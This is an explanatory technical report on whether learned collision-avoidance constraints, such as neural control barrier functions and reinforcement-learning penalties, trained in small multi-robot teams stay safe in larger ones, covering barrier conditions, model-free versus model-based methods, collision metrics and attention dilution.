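# Do safety constraints learned in small groups of agents still hold in larger ones?

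## What is a learned safety constraint, and when is it model-free?

Teams of robots, drones and automated vehicles have to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another, for example in warehouses, in road traffic or when a drone swarm searches a forest. For a long time, engineers wrote the collision-avoidance rules by hand. Hand-written rules work well for a few vehicles that move in simple ways, but they are much harder to find for large teams with complicated motion. Since around 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to supply the rules instead.

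Such training usually takes place in a small simulated group. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), Zhang, Garg and Fan trained networks with 16 agents and then ran them on teams of more than 1,000. Whether a rule still holds in the larger team depends partly on the type of rule and on whether its designers used the equations of motion to obtain it. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) covers shields that correct an agent's actions at run time, barrier certificates that a network learns, and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which agents improve their policies by trial and reward. Barrier functions are central to much of this work and predate their neural versions.

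### The barrier condition

Consider a team of N agents, an agent being one robot, drone or vehicle that chooses its own actions. Each agent has a state x, which holds its position and usually its speed and heading, and applies a control input u, such as an acceleration or a steering rate. Its dynamics, the equations that say how the state changes, take the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time, f for what the agent does when it applies no control (a vehicle that coasts, say) and g for the effect of the control. The control has limits, since no vehicle can brake infinitely hard.

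*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) adds to this description a sensing radius R and the radius r of a circle enclosing each agent's body. An agent senses only the other agents and obstacles within R, which make up its neighbourhood. Two agents collide when their centres come within 2r of each other. In the simulations R is 0.5 and r is 0.05, so an agent can sense a neighbour at five times the collision distance.

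The safe set holds every state in which no agent touches another agent or an obstacle. Being in this set now does not guarantee safety later, since two agents a metre apart and moving towards each other at high speed are in it but will leave it a moment later. A controller therefore needs a control-invariant set within the safe set. From every state in a control-invariant set, some permitted control can keep the system inside that set forever.

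A control barrier function (CBF) describes such a set by a single number. It is a smooth function h of the state, and the states where h is zero or positive must all lie in the safe set. At each of those states some permitted control must also give

h′ + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that rises with h and is zero at zero. Most implementations simply multiply h by a positive constant. Control theorists call h a certificate, since finding one proves something about the system. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) treats barrier functions alongside Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles down, and contraction metrics.

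The condition works because h measures how much margin is left. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls with the margin and reaches zero at the edge of the set. With a constant α, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that a simpler rule forbidding any decrease in h would be too restrictive, since a robot could then never reduce its margin to do its task.

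The condition is usually applied as a safety filter, a run-time step that changes a proposed action as little as possible. A nominal controller, which heads for the goal and ignores collisions, proposes an action u_nom. The filter then looks for the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to h′ + α(h) ≥ 0. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) restates the classical result that a system that starts with h ≥ 0 and applies this filter keeps h ≥ 0 at all later times. Because u enters the dynamics linearly, h′ is also linear in u, and the search is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the program may have no solution when safety and actuator constraints conflict. For a single condition, a valid barrier rules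 this out, which is why the definition refers only to permitted controls.

### Two agents in a corridor

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, derived a barrier for robot teams from a simple consideration about braking. Suppose two agents head straight for each other in a corridor too narrow for swerving. Their centres are a distance d apart, and that distance shrinks at the closing speed v. Each agent can brake at a rate of at most a, so together they can reduce v at a rate of 2a, and bringing v down to zero uses up v²/(4a) of distance. The barrier is whatever distance remains beyond that:

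h = d − 2r − v²/(4a)

Once the agents move apart, the braking term drops out.

If 2r = 1 m, a = 2 m/s² and d = 6 m, agents closing at 6 m/s need 36/8 = 4.5 m to stop and have 5 m, so h = 0.5. At 8 m/s they need 8 m, so h = −3. In this second state the agents have not yet touched, but a collision is certain because even if both brake as hard as they can, they meet at about 4.9 m/s.

If the two agents jointly reduce their closing speed at a rate b, then h′ = −v + vb/(2a). Full braking means b = 2a, which gives h′ = 0 and satisfies the condition wherever h is zero or positive. Some permitted control therefore always satisfies the condition there, so h is a valid barrier. With α equal to 1 per second and the agents 6 m apart and closing at 6 m/s, a filter would require b to be at least 3.67 m/s² out of their combined maximum of 4 m/s², so they must brake almost at once and almost fully. At 12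 m apart and the same speed, h is 6.5, the condition requires no braking, and the filter does not change the nominal controller's output.

Distance alone does not work as a barrier here. The function d − 2r is 5 at both closing speeds, although one pair can stop and the other cannot. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on braking at that instant because brakes change speed only over time. At 8 m/s the condition is −8 + 5 ≥ 0, which is false and cannot be made true by any action available at that instant. Raising α to 2 changes the left side to −8 + 10, so the condition is satisfied even though the pair is about to crash.

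A common fix is to build the speed into h. For the hand-made barriers they use as a comparison, Zhang and colleagues take the squared distance minus (2r)², call it h₀, and set h = h₀′ + α₀h₀ with a constant α₀. Braking then appears in the condition. But a barrier has to reflect what the vehicles can physically do, and this function omits the braking limit a. With α₀ = 3, it gives h = 9, well above zero, for the pair that cannot avoid colliding.

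It also has to reflect what the other agent will do. The 4a in the formula is correct only if both agents brake. If only one does, the pair closing at 6 m/s needs 9 m instead of 4.5 m, and crashes. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes the barrier as a contract among the agents, with each agent evaluating it for itself. In Wang and colleagues' teams of robots with different acceleration limits, each robot takes a share of the avoidance proportional to its limit.

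### Training a neural barrier

For a drone with twelve or more state variables, nobody has a formula as convenient as the one for the corridor. A neural barrier function replaces the formula with a network, which training adjusts until it satisfies the barrier conditions on sampled states. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has three parts in *GCBF+*, and the earlier multi-agent methods use close variants of them:

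- on states with the label "safe", max(0, γ − h), which penalises the network unless h is clearly positive;
- on states with the label "unsafe", max(0, γ + h), which penalises it unless h is clearly negative;
- on every sampled state, max(0, γ − h′ − α(h)), which penalises it where the rate condition fails.

The constant γ is a small margin. *GCBF+* uses 0.02, with α = 1 and a weight of 0.2 on the rate term. A network that had learned only the gap between two agents would do well on many labels, but on the doomed pair in the corridor its rate penalty would be 0.02 + 8 − 5 = 3.02 before weighting.

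A second network, the policy, trains at the same time. The rate term depends on the agents' actions, so reducing it improves both the barrier and the policy. Another term keeps the policy moving toward the goal. Qin and colleagues penalise the distance between the policy's action and the nominal controller's, with a weight of 0.1. This penalty conflicts with safety because the nominal controller does not avoid other agents. *GCBF+* avoids most of this conflict by training the policy to imitate the output of a safety filter built on the current barrier.

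A poor rule for labelling states can make the training loss impossible for a valid barrier to satisfy. Methods before *GCBF+* generally labelled a state safe if it had no collision, some with a fixed margin around the unsafe states. That rule labels the pair closing at 8 m/s safe, so the loss requires a positive h at a state from which no control can prevent a crash, and no valid barrier is positive there. Zhang and colleagues instead simulate the team from each state under the latest policy, for 32 time steps in most of their environments. They label the state safe if the agent stays clear throughout and unsafe if it is already in collision, and they leave all other states unlabelled. A finite run only approximates "for ever", but it does exclude from the safe set states in which an agent is moving too fast to stop.

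The training data come from the agents themselves. Qin and colleagues run a group under its current policy, with a random action 5% of the time. They update both networks on the recorded states, then run the group again. The networks are therefore trained on situations that arise in a team of that size. To work in a larger team, they must at least accept a different number of neighbours. Qin and colleagues process each neighbour with the same weights and keep the largest value of every feature, so the networks can take any number of neighbours and their order doesn't affect the result. The later methods use a graph neural network (GNN), which also processes each neighbour with shared weights but then takes a sum weighted by each neighbour's importance.

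Even a loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold on the sampled states, which does not prove safety. Qin and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions in their tests mainly to states where the trained network violates the conditions.

### Penalties and cost limits

Most reinforcement learning methods put safety into the reward instead of using a barrier. *GCBF+* includes a comparison with InforMARL, a multi-agent reinforcement learning method that uses a graph neural network. Zhang and colleagues gave InforMARL a reward with a collision term, which is zero when two agents' centres are more than 4r apart, falls linearly to −1 as the distance shrinks to 2r, and stays at −1 at shorter distances. The reward also includes a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for departing from the nominal controller, each with its own weight.

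A policy trained in this way learns to trade off collisions against progress. For example, in the scoring that Qin and colleagues use to evaluate their tests, an agent earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 each time it enters the dangerous set, so an agent that enters it four times on the way still scores 6. A heavier penalty changes how much progress offsets a collision, but the policy still trades one against the other. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, write that with reward design even the optimal policy need not satisfy the safety constraints.

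The other common approach takes collisions out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost. Training then maximises the reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost, a formulation known as a constrained Markov decision process. A multiplier usually enforces the limit by raising the weight of the cost while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it afterwards. The natural limit for collisions is zero, but Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work found unstable training and poor policies at that limit.

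Taking an expectation also lets good states offset bad ones, even with a barrier condition. Suppose a policy violates the condition by 1 in one state and satisfies it with 1 to spare in another. The average violation over the two states is zero, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero on the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore average only the positive part of the violation, which gives 0.5 in this example, so the same limit excludes the policy.

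Guerrier and colleagues sort safety methods in reinforcement learning into soft constraints, which encourage safe behaviour, hard constraints, which intervene in the agent's actions, and probabilistic constraints, which limit the chance of a violation. Penalties and limits on expected cost are soft constraints, while a barrier with a filter is a hard constraint. A neural barrier is harder to classify, because it may be used to train the policy but not at run time, as in *GCBF+*. An engineer can still evaluate the barrier function state by state after training, whereas all that remains of a penalty is its effect on the policy's behaviour.

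### Where a dynamics model can enter

A method is model-free if it learns from observed transitions (this state, this action, that next state) without using the dynamics equations. A method that uses the equations anywhere is model-based. Model-free methods in this field usually still train in simulators, which contain the equations, but the learning algorithm has no access to them. Learning without the equations takes more data. Qin and colleagues gave their model-free comparison methods a thousand times as many training samples as the model-based ones so that the model-free methods could reach their best performance.

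The equations of motion can enter through the training loss, whose rate term contains h′. Both Qin and colleagues and *GCBF+* estimate h′ from the values of h at two successive time steps, which a simulator could provide. But training also depends on how h′ would change if the policy acted differently, and these methods compute that by differentiating through the equations of motion. *GCBF+* uses the functions f and g again in the quadratic program whose solutions the policy imitates.

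A filter at run time also needs the dynamics, because it must work out which actions satisfy the condition before the agent takes one. The method of Qin and colleagues, usually called MACBF, can include such a filter, in which the agent uses gradient descent to search for a small correction when the policy's action violates the rate condition. GCBF, the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues, originally had a similar step, which required the agents to exchange their control inputs. The comparison in *GCBF+* omits that step. GCBF+ itself has no filter at run time, and each agent runs only its policy network.

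The certificate itself can also come from the dynamics, before any training. The corridor barrier is an example, with its braking limits entered by hand. When no formula is available, numerical methods such as reachability analysis use the equations of the dynamics to compute the states from which an agent can still avoid a collision. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) connects that analysis with barrier functions. The computation grows quickly with the size of the system, and Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason for not using a related approach on large teams.

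*Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of doing without the equations in all three places, for a single pair of fixed-wing aircraft. It starts from a general method in which both aircraft carry out a chosen evasive manoeuvre, and h is the smallest margin over the required separation along the way. Closed formulas for h exist only for simple manoeuvres, which can make poor barriers. If the manoeuvre is to fly straight on, two aircraft pointing at each other get a negative h however far apart they are, even when they have ample time to turn.

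Squires and colleagues ran 50,000 simulated episodes under a controller that only follows waypoints, recorded the closest approach in each, and fitted a network to predict it from the starting state. They then repeated the process with the new barrier as part of the manoeuvre, which enlarges the set of states that count as safe. A filter also has to know how each possible action would change h, and this again requires a model, even if h was learned from data alone. They use a second network to predict that change.

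In simulation, about 9% of episodes ended in a collision without the barrier, and between 0 and 0.8% did with it. The network's estimate of the margin was too high in 1 to 2.5% of validation cases, even after three standard deviations were subtracted from it, so the strict guarantee is lost. There were never more than two aircraft, so the result doesn't show whether the barrier works in larger teams.

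Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to whole teams in a method called DGPPO. They train a network to predict the worst violation that will occur if all agents keep following their current policy, and they prove that the exact value of this quantity is a discrete-time barrier function. They treat the dynamics as unknown and so cannot differentiate through them. Instead, they use sampled actions and outcomes to estimate how the policy should change.

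*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a method between model-based and model-free. A network first learns the dynamics from data, and backup manoeuvres simulated with that learned model provide the labels for the barrier. The designers don't need to start with equations for the dynamics, but any error in the learned model carries over into the barrier. It seems best to treat such a method as model-based, with a model of uncertain quality.

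The table lists the main methods by where the dynamics equations enter the safety part of each.

| Method | In the training loss | In a run-time filter | In computing the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking barrier of Wang and colleagues | nothing to train | yes | yes, by hand |
| MACBF | yes | yes, if the refinement step is on | no, fitted to samples |
| GCBF | yes | yes, if the refinement step is on | no, fitted to samples |
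| GCBF+ | yes | no filter | no, fitted to samples with labels from simulated runs |
| Aircraft-pair barrier of Squires and colleagues | no | no, with the second network | no, fitted to recorded episodes |
| DGPPO | no | no filter | no, fitted to observed transitions |
| InforMARL | no | no filter | no certificate |

A method marked "no" in the table may still use a model elsewhere in its controller. For example, engineers compute the linear-quadratic regulator, a common nominal controller, from a linear model of the vehicle. Qin and colleagues fed its output even to their model-free comparison methods.

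Not all neural barriers are model-free. The three best-known multi-agent ones, MACBF, GCBF and GCBF+, were all trained with known dynamics. Qin and colleagues list MACBF among methods with access to the exact model, Zhang and colleagues call GCBF model-based learning, and the DGPPO paper names known dynamics as a limitation of its predecessors. This complicates the best-known comparisons, such as GCBF+ against InforMARL. GCBF+ uses a barrier and the equations of motion, while InforMARL uses only a penalty, so a difference in their collision rates cannot by itself show whether the barrier or the equations mattered.

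## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as failure?

The claim is that learned safety rules fail in larger teams, especially rules learned without a dynamics model. It seldom appears in a single sentence; different researchers have stated different parts of it, usually while explaining how their own method improves on earlier ones.

### Statements for and against

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*. They trained several methods with 3 agents and tested them with up to 21 on a map of the same size. They write that all methods except their own "fail to maintain safety and often break down". The other three methods were all model-free: DGPPO, InforMARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which trains a team's policies under a limit on expected cost. In their own method, a learned policy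 picks intermediate goals and a fixed controller uses the dynamics to keep the agents apart. They attribute the failures to the change in conditions between training and testing and to the more complex interactions in larger groups, and do not name the lack of a model as the cause.

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) make two remarks that are easy to confuse, one about generalization and one about guarantees. The first is that when a network learns the result of a reachability analysis for several agents, the solution "does not generalize to new scenarios involving different agents". Reachability analysis is ordinarily model-based, so this remark isn't specifically about model-free methods. The second contrasts DGPPO, which they call model-free, with their own filter, which uses the dynamics to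 compute a barrier for each pair of agents and so has a firm guarantee for that pair. They do not say that DGPPO fails in larger teams.

In *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues write that earlier barriers trained on, say, 8 agents "cannot theoretically certify safety" for 1,000, and they offer a theorem that covers teams of any size. Those barriers include their own GCBF, which they had trained with known dynamics, so the statement is not about model-free learning either. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) comes closer to a general contrast. According to that review, purely learned barriers scale more easily but give weaker guarantees, and strong enforcement often requires substantial knowledge of the system.

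Other researchers have claimed the opposite since 2021, when Qin and colleagues wrote that policies trained with 8 agents can control up to 1,024 with few collisions. They said only their laptop's computing power kept them from testing more. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) tests policies trained with 3 agents on groups of up to 20 and describes the loss of safety as graceful. These policies run without a safety filter but learned from one that used the dynamics.

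Most of these statements are compatible. For example, a policy can have few collisions in a team of 1,024 agents but no certificate for a team of that size.

### Weak, middle and strong forms

The weak form of the claim is that no guarantee carries over from the small team to the large one. Only a proof can settle this. The weak form also assumes that the small team had a guarantee, and often it did not. Qin and colleagues bound how well the barrier conditions hold on new data, but only if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. They acknowledge that the bound does not cover the states that arise when the trained controller runs the agents. They expect repeated retraining to make this gap negligible, but the retraining data come from the small team and may not include situations that arise in a much larger one.

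The middle form of the claim is that collisions become more frequent in practice. Testing it requires measuring collisions at both the training size and the larger size, because a policy that does badly in a large team may have done just as badly in a small one. Gadipudi and colleagues trained two stripped-down versions of their method with 3 agents, and both had a collision in every episode with 16. With 3 agents, one version had collided in 8% of episodes, so its safety collapsed in the larger team. The other had already collided in 98%, so its result with 16 agents is little evidence about the effect of team size.

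The strong form of the claim is that safety falls as the team grows because the method used no dynamics model. If so, an otherwise identical model-based method should lose less safety. The comparison by Guo and colleagues doesn't isolate this factor, because their method also applies a hand-derived constraint at every time step and the other three methods don't.

Some evidence also counts against the strong form as a general rule. The policy that went from 8% to 100% had learned only from actions that a dynamics-based filter had already corrected, so using a model in training did not protect it. Model-free policies also differ widely from one another. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that had met at most four opponents in training raced against larger fields. Averaged over all field sizes, policies trained alone had a crash rate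 of 78% in those races, compared with 23% for policies trained against a varied league of opponents. Both kinds learned by trial and reward, so the gap probably comes from whom they had trained against. Even the league-trained policies completed only 56% of races with eight competing agents, which supports the middle form.

### More agents, denser agents, more neighbours

"More agents" can refer to three changes. The area can grow in proportion to the number of agents, N, so that density stays the same. The extra agents can share the original space, which raises density. Or each agent can have more neighbours within its sensing radius, either because density has risen or because the agents sense farther.

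A simple estimate connects these quantities. If agents are scattered at random over a plane, the expected number of neighbours within a sensing radius R is about

density × πR²

In three dimensions, the volume (4/3)πR³ replaces the area. The estimate leaves out walls and includes the agent itself, which matters only in small teams.

Suppose 20 robots work in a hall of 10 by 10 metres and each senses others within 2 m. The density is 0.2 robots per square metre and the sensing area is 12.6 m², so a robot has about 2.5 neighbours. The table compares this case with three ways of running 80 robots.

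| Robots | Hall | Sensing radius | Density per m² | Expected neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 × 10 m | 2 m | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 20 × 20 m | 2 m | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 10 × 10 m | 2 m | 0.8 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 × 20 m | 4 m | 0.2 | 10 |

In the larger hall with the same sensors, each robot's situation is much the same as before, even though the team is four times as big. With longer-range sensors in that hall, a robot has as much room as before, but its network has to process four times as many neighbours. In the crowded small hall, it has more neighbours and less room to avoid them. A rule could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a result for "80 robots" means little without the area and the sensing radius.

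Published tests differ in this way. Qin and colleagues enlarged the area in their ground-robot tests to keep the density similar. Guo and colleagues kept the area fixed, as did Gadipudi and colleagues, so in their tests N, density and neighbourhood size all rose together. In the scaling tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, agents sense others within 3 m in an arena of 10 by 10 m. By the estimate above, and not counting itself, each agent has about 0.6 neighbours in a team of 3 and 5.4 in a team of 20.

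Tests with the same N can differ greatly in how crowded the agents are. Zhang and colleagues trained 8 agents in a square with sides of length 4, where each agent has on average about 0.4 neighbours within its sensing radius of 0.5. They then tested 1,024 agents in squares with sides of 8, 16 or 32. The expected number of neighbours is about 12.6 in the smallest square and 0.8 in the largest, so the largest is only about twice as crowded as training.

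When density and the number of agents rise together, it is hard to tell which caused a failure. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) describes a method whose safety rate for simulated surface vessels was nearly 100% with up to 512 agents and close to 80% with 1,024. The paper links the drop to much higher density and more frequent interactions. A run with 1,024 vessels in twice the area would have shown whether the number alone mattered.

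Average density can also understate crowding. In one of Gadipudi and colleagues' layouts, the agents start on a circle and each has its goal on the opposite side, so they all head for the middle at once. The number of neighbours there is well above the estimate for randomly scattered agents, and it grows with every agent added.

### Counting collisions

Whether a method appears to fail also depends on what the testers count. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run. With 1,024 agents and a safety rate of 99%, about ten agents collide. If each agent's chance of colliding were independent of the others', the probability of a run without any collision would be

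0.99^1024 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. In a team of 8 with the same safety rate, 92% of runs would be free of collisions. One author could therefore report that safety held steady at 99% from 8 agents to 1,024, and another that almost every run of the large team had a collision, and both would be right.

The per-agent rate is the fairer measure of whether the learned rule itself got worse, because the share of collision-free runs tends to fall as N grows even if every agent is as safe as before. The whole-team figure may matter more when deciding whether to fly the team at all, particularly if a single crash is unacceptable. Again assuming independence, the per-agent safety rate would have to be about 99.93% for a team of 1,024 agents to have an even chance of a collision-free run.

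Independence is only a rough assumption. A collision between agents involves two of them, so ten collided agents may mean only five collisions. If the 1,024 agents formed 512 separate pairs and each pair had a 1% chance of colliding, the chance of a collision-free run would be 0.99^512, or about 6 in 1,000. That is about 170 times the first figure, with the same safety rate. Collisions can also cluster where many routes cross, and some starting layouts are harder than others. In the extreme case, every agent collides in 1% of runs and no agent collides in the rest. The safety rate is still 99%, but 99% of runs are collision-free. Testers therefore have to count collision-free runs directly, because the per-agent rate does not determine their number.

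Gadipudi and colleagues report the share of episodes with any collision. For their full method with 20 agents in random layouts, the share was 3.3%, or about 10 of 300 episodes. If each of those episodes had a single collision between two agents, 20 of 6,000 agents collided, and the safety rate would be 99.7%. The worst results also look milder as a safety rate. Every 16-agent episode had a collision, but if only one agent hit an obstacle each time, the safety rate would be 94%.

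The meaning of "safety rate" also varies between papers. Qin and colleagues average over time steps as well as agents, so their rate is the share of time that agents are not in collision. If every agent in a team were in collision for 10 of 1,000 steps, their rate would be 99%, but the share of agents that never collide would be zero. The two measures can differ this much because agents in these simulations can carry on after a collision. Zhang and colleagues state that their agents do, so their reaching rate can include agents that a real crash would have stopped.

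### Safety and reaching

A safety rate means little without the share of agents that reach their goals, because a team that never moves has a perfect safety rate. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) describes a method that had no collisions at any team size tested, but whose success rate fell from 88% to 68% as the team grew. The first agents to arrive filled the limited space around the goals, and the method's safety layer kept the others away until their time ran out.

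Agents can also reach their goals without avoiding collisions. The version of Gadipudi and colleagues' method that went from 8% to 100% of episodes with a collision still brought 99.9% of its agents to their goals in the 16-agent test. In the same paper, a rival method called CBF-RL, which adds barrier terms to the reward, had collisions in only 4.7% of episodes in one setting with 3 agents and 4 obstacles, but none of its agents reached their goals.

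The success rate counts agents that both stay safe and reach their goals, so it does not show which of the two failed. In the test with 1,024 surface vessels, about 80% stayed safe and about 50% both stayed safe and arrived. So roughly 20% collided, and another 30% avoided every collision but did not reach their goals.

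## Why might a constraint learned in a small group fail in a larger one?

A rule learned in a small team could become less safe in a larger one for at least five reasons. Agents may meet arrangements of neighbours that never arose in training. Their networks may be bad at combining information from many neighbours, and those neighbours may behave differently in a crowd. Errors that were too rare to matter in training may also add up. These four problems can affect methods with or without a dynamics model. The fifth affects only model-free methods, because without the equations of motion an agent cannot calculate whether an action is safe before taking it. The usual scaling test, which adds agents to a fixed area, does not separate these causes.

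### Neighbourhoods missing from the training data

Training fits a barrier to sampled states, and a small team produces few crowded ones. Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 agents in a square with sides of 4, using a sensing range of 0.5. Ignoring the walls, the probability that another agent starts within range is π × 0.5²/4², or about 4.9%. With seven other agents, about 70% of agents start with no neighbour in range, and about 1 in 280 starts with three or more. In the most crowded two-dimensional test, with 1,024 agents in a square with sides of 8, about 93% start with eight or more neighbours, which is more than any agent could have had in training. Agents bunch up when their paths cross, so the training data include somewhat more crowding than the starting positions suggest.

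The network applies the same weights to every neighbour, so it can return a value for twelve neighbours as well as for one, but nothing ensures that the value is right. Crowded states also pose a different kind of problem. An agent with a single neighbour can usually dodge to either side. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, study one robot among simulated pedestrians and point out that above about one pedestrian per square metre, avoiding one person can push the robot into another's path. A network trained with only one or two neighbours at a time has had little chance to learn this.

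Retraining on runs of the latest policy does not supply the missing states, because those runs still involve only the small team. The theorems that cover teams of any size don't show that the constraint holds in those states either, because they assume that the barrier condition already holds in every possible neighbourhood. That includes crowded neighbourhoods, since about 90 agents of the size used in *GCBF+* could fit within one sensing radius without overlapping.

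A dynamics model does not remove this problem. Its equations describe how agents move from a sampled state, but they do not determine what the network will output in a state that training never sampled. GCBF+ used the equations in training and DGPPO did not, and both learned from small teams.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's neighbourhood matters more than the total number of agents. In the DGPPO paper, Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 agents and still measured a safety rate of 98.5% with 512 agents at the same density. They add that they cannot deploy the method at much higher densities, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to changes in the distribution of states. They offer this as an explanation, and even a measured drop in safety at high density would not prove it, since a crowded space is harder to cross safely under any rule.

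### Combining many neighbours

A network that accepts any number of neighbours has to reduce them to a summary of fixed length, and the way it does so affects what happens when the number grows. Qin and colleagues keep the largest value of each feature, and other networks add the features up. GCBF+ and DGPPO use softmax attention, in which a small network gives each neighbour a score s and the neighbour's weight is

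e^s / (sum of e^s over all neighbours)

The weights always add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average.

Suppose each neighbour contributes 1 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it is harmless. Attention gives the dangerous neighbour a score of 3 and each harmless one a score of 0. The table shows the summary for one dangerous neighbour in crowds of different sizes.

| Harmless neighbours | Maximum | Sum | Attention weight on the dangerous neighbour | Attention average |
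|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

If the later layers have learned to brake when the average is above 0.5, the agent brakes with 12 harmless neighbours around it but not with 50, although the danger is the same. This effect is called attention dilution. Using a sum instead can make the agent brake when there is no danger. Twelve harmless neighbours alone add up to 1.2, the same total as one dangerous neighbour and two harmless ones, so an agent that had learned to brake at 1.2 would brake in both cases.

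The maximum doesn't change in this example, but when there is more than one feature, it can mix features from different neighbours. Suppose one neighbour is close and moving away while another is distant and approaching fast. The maxima are then "close" and "approaching fast", as if a single neighbour were both. A network can avoid this by learning a feature that combines distance and speed. Without such a feature, false combinations become more likely with every neighbour added.

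The scores in the table are invented for illustration, and a trained network might behave differently. For example, it could give the dangerous neighbour a score of 6.2, which would keep that neighbour's weight at 0.91 among 50 harmless ones. The score needed to maintain this weight rises only with the logarithm of the number of harmless neighbours. However, training in a small team does little to encourage the higher score, because with two harmless neighbours it raises the weight only from 0.91 to about 0.996.

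The network could also give harmless neighbours very low scores. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the attention weights of GCBF+ against distance, the weights approached zero near the edge of the sensing radius, although no term in the loss required this. Distant agents should therefore dilute the average very little, though agents at middle distances could still dilute it. The fading also keeps the barrier from jumping when a neighbour enters or leaves the radius. Training may have included some long lists of neighbours too. The GCBF+ graph treats every point where a laser range-finder beam hits an obstacle as a neighbour, and training included eight obstacles, so an agent beside one of them could have had several such neighbours.

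Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal ran an ablation that changed only how many neighbours a robot's network takes in, keeping the policy network and the reward the same. They trained the robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 metre arena and tested it with up to 21. The network has a fixed row of slots, which hold the pedestrians in order of distance, and unused slots hold a constant. One version fills only a limited number of slots with the nearest pedestrians, and the other has no such cap. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

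| Pedestrians | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 17 | 94.0% | 25.4% |
| 19 | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| 21 | 86.4% | 2.0% |

The capped and uncapped versions have identical scores up to 15 pedestrians, which suggests that the cap takes effect only beyond the training range. From 15 to 21 pedestrians, the capped version's score fell by about 8 percentage points, which is roughly the effect of the harder and less familiar crowd alone. The uncapped version's score fell by about 93 percentage points in equally dense crowds, so most of its drop came from the way the extra pedestrians entered the network.

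This doesn't confirm attention dilution, because the network that collapsed used no attention. The paper attributes the collapse to input slots that held a constant during training and then began to carry data, which upset the scaling of the inputs. A network that takes a maximum, a sum or an attention average has no such slots. The paper blames dilution for the results of two attention-based rivals, SARL and DS-RNN, whose scores fell from 47.0% and 43.6% with 11 pedestrians to 9.8% and 12.0% with 21. But both scored below 50% even inside the training range, so they had some other problem too. The score of ORCA, a hand-written method that picks velocities by geometry and involves no training, also fell, from 95.2% to 74.8%, so part of any decline in this test reflects the difficulty of the crowd.

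The problem of combining neighbours can also arise when the dynamics model is known. GCBF+ and DGPPO both use graph attention, and knowing the braking limits does not restore a neighbour's attention weight once the softmax has reduced it.

### The behaviour of the neighbours

An agent's margin of safety changes when its neighbours move as well as when it moves itself. In *GCBF+* the rate of change of the barrier for one agent is

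h′ = Σ (∂h/∂x_j) · (f(x_j) + g(x_j)u_j)

where the sum runs over every agent j in the neighbourhood, including the agent itself. Each neighbour's control u_j appears in it. Whether the barrier condition holds for one agent therefore depends on what the others do, and they choose their actions according to their own surroundings.

A third vehicle can prevent the two agents in the corridor from meeting the condition. At 6 m apart and closing at 6 m/s (h = 0.5), they needed a combined braking rate of at least 3.67 m/s² and could manage 4. If a third vehicle is so close behind one of them that that agent brakes at only 1 m/s² to avoid being hit from the rear, the combined rate falls to 3. This gives h′ = −1.5 and h′ + h = −1, so the condition fails even though the other agent is braking as hard as it can. The original pair's positions and speeds are the same as before, and the other agent may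 not be able to sense the third vehicle.

Such unseen influences are rare in a small team. By the same random-placement estimate, an agent in the 8-agent training square has on average about one other agent between one and two sensing radii away, compared with about 38 in the 1,024-agent test. Any of these can affect what the agent's neighbours do next, and some will soon come within its sensing radius.

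Zhang and colleagues write that the condition holds at run time if all other agents follow the policy used in training. In a larger team, all the agents still run the same network, but it can produce different actions when more agents are nearby. The contract among agents that Qin and colleagues describe can therefore break down even if no agent changes its policy.

The labels used in training depend on a similar assumption. GCBF+ labels a state safe after simulating about one second of motion in the small team. DGPPO learns to predict the worst future violation under the current policy. The result that extends this to teams assumes that an agent's local observation is enough to determine that future, which is easier to satisfy when there are hardly any other agents just outside its observation range.

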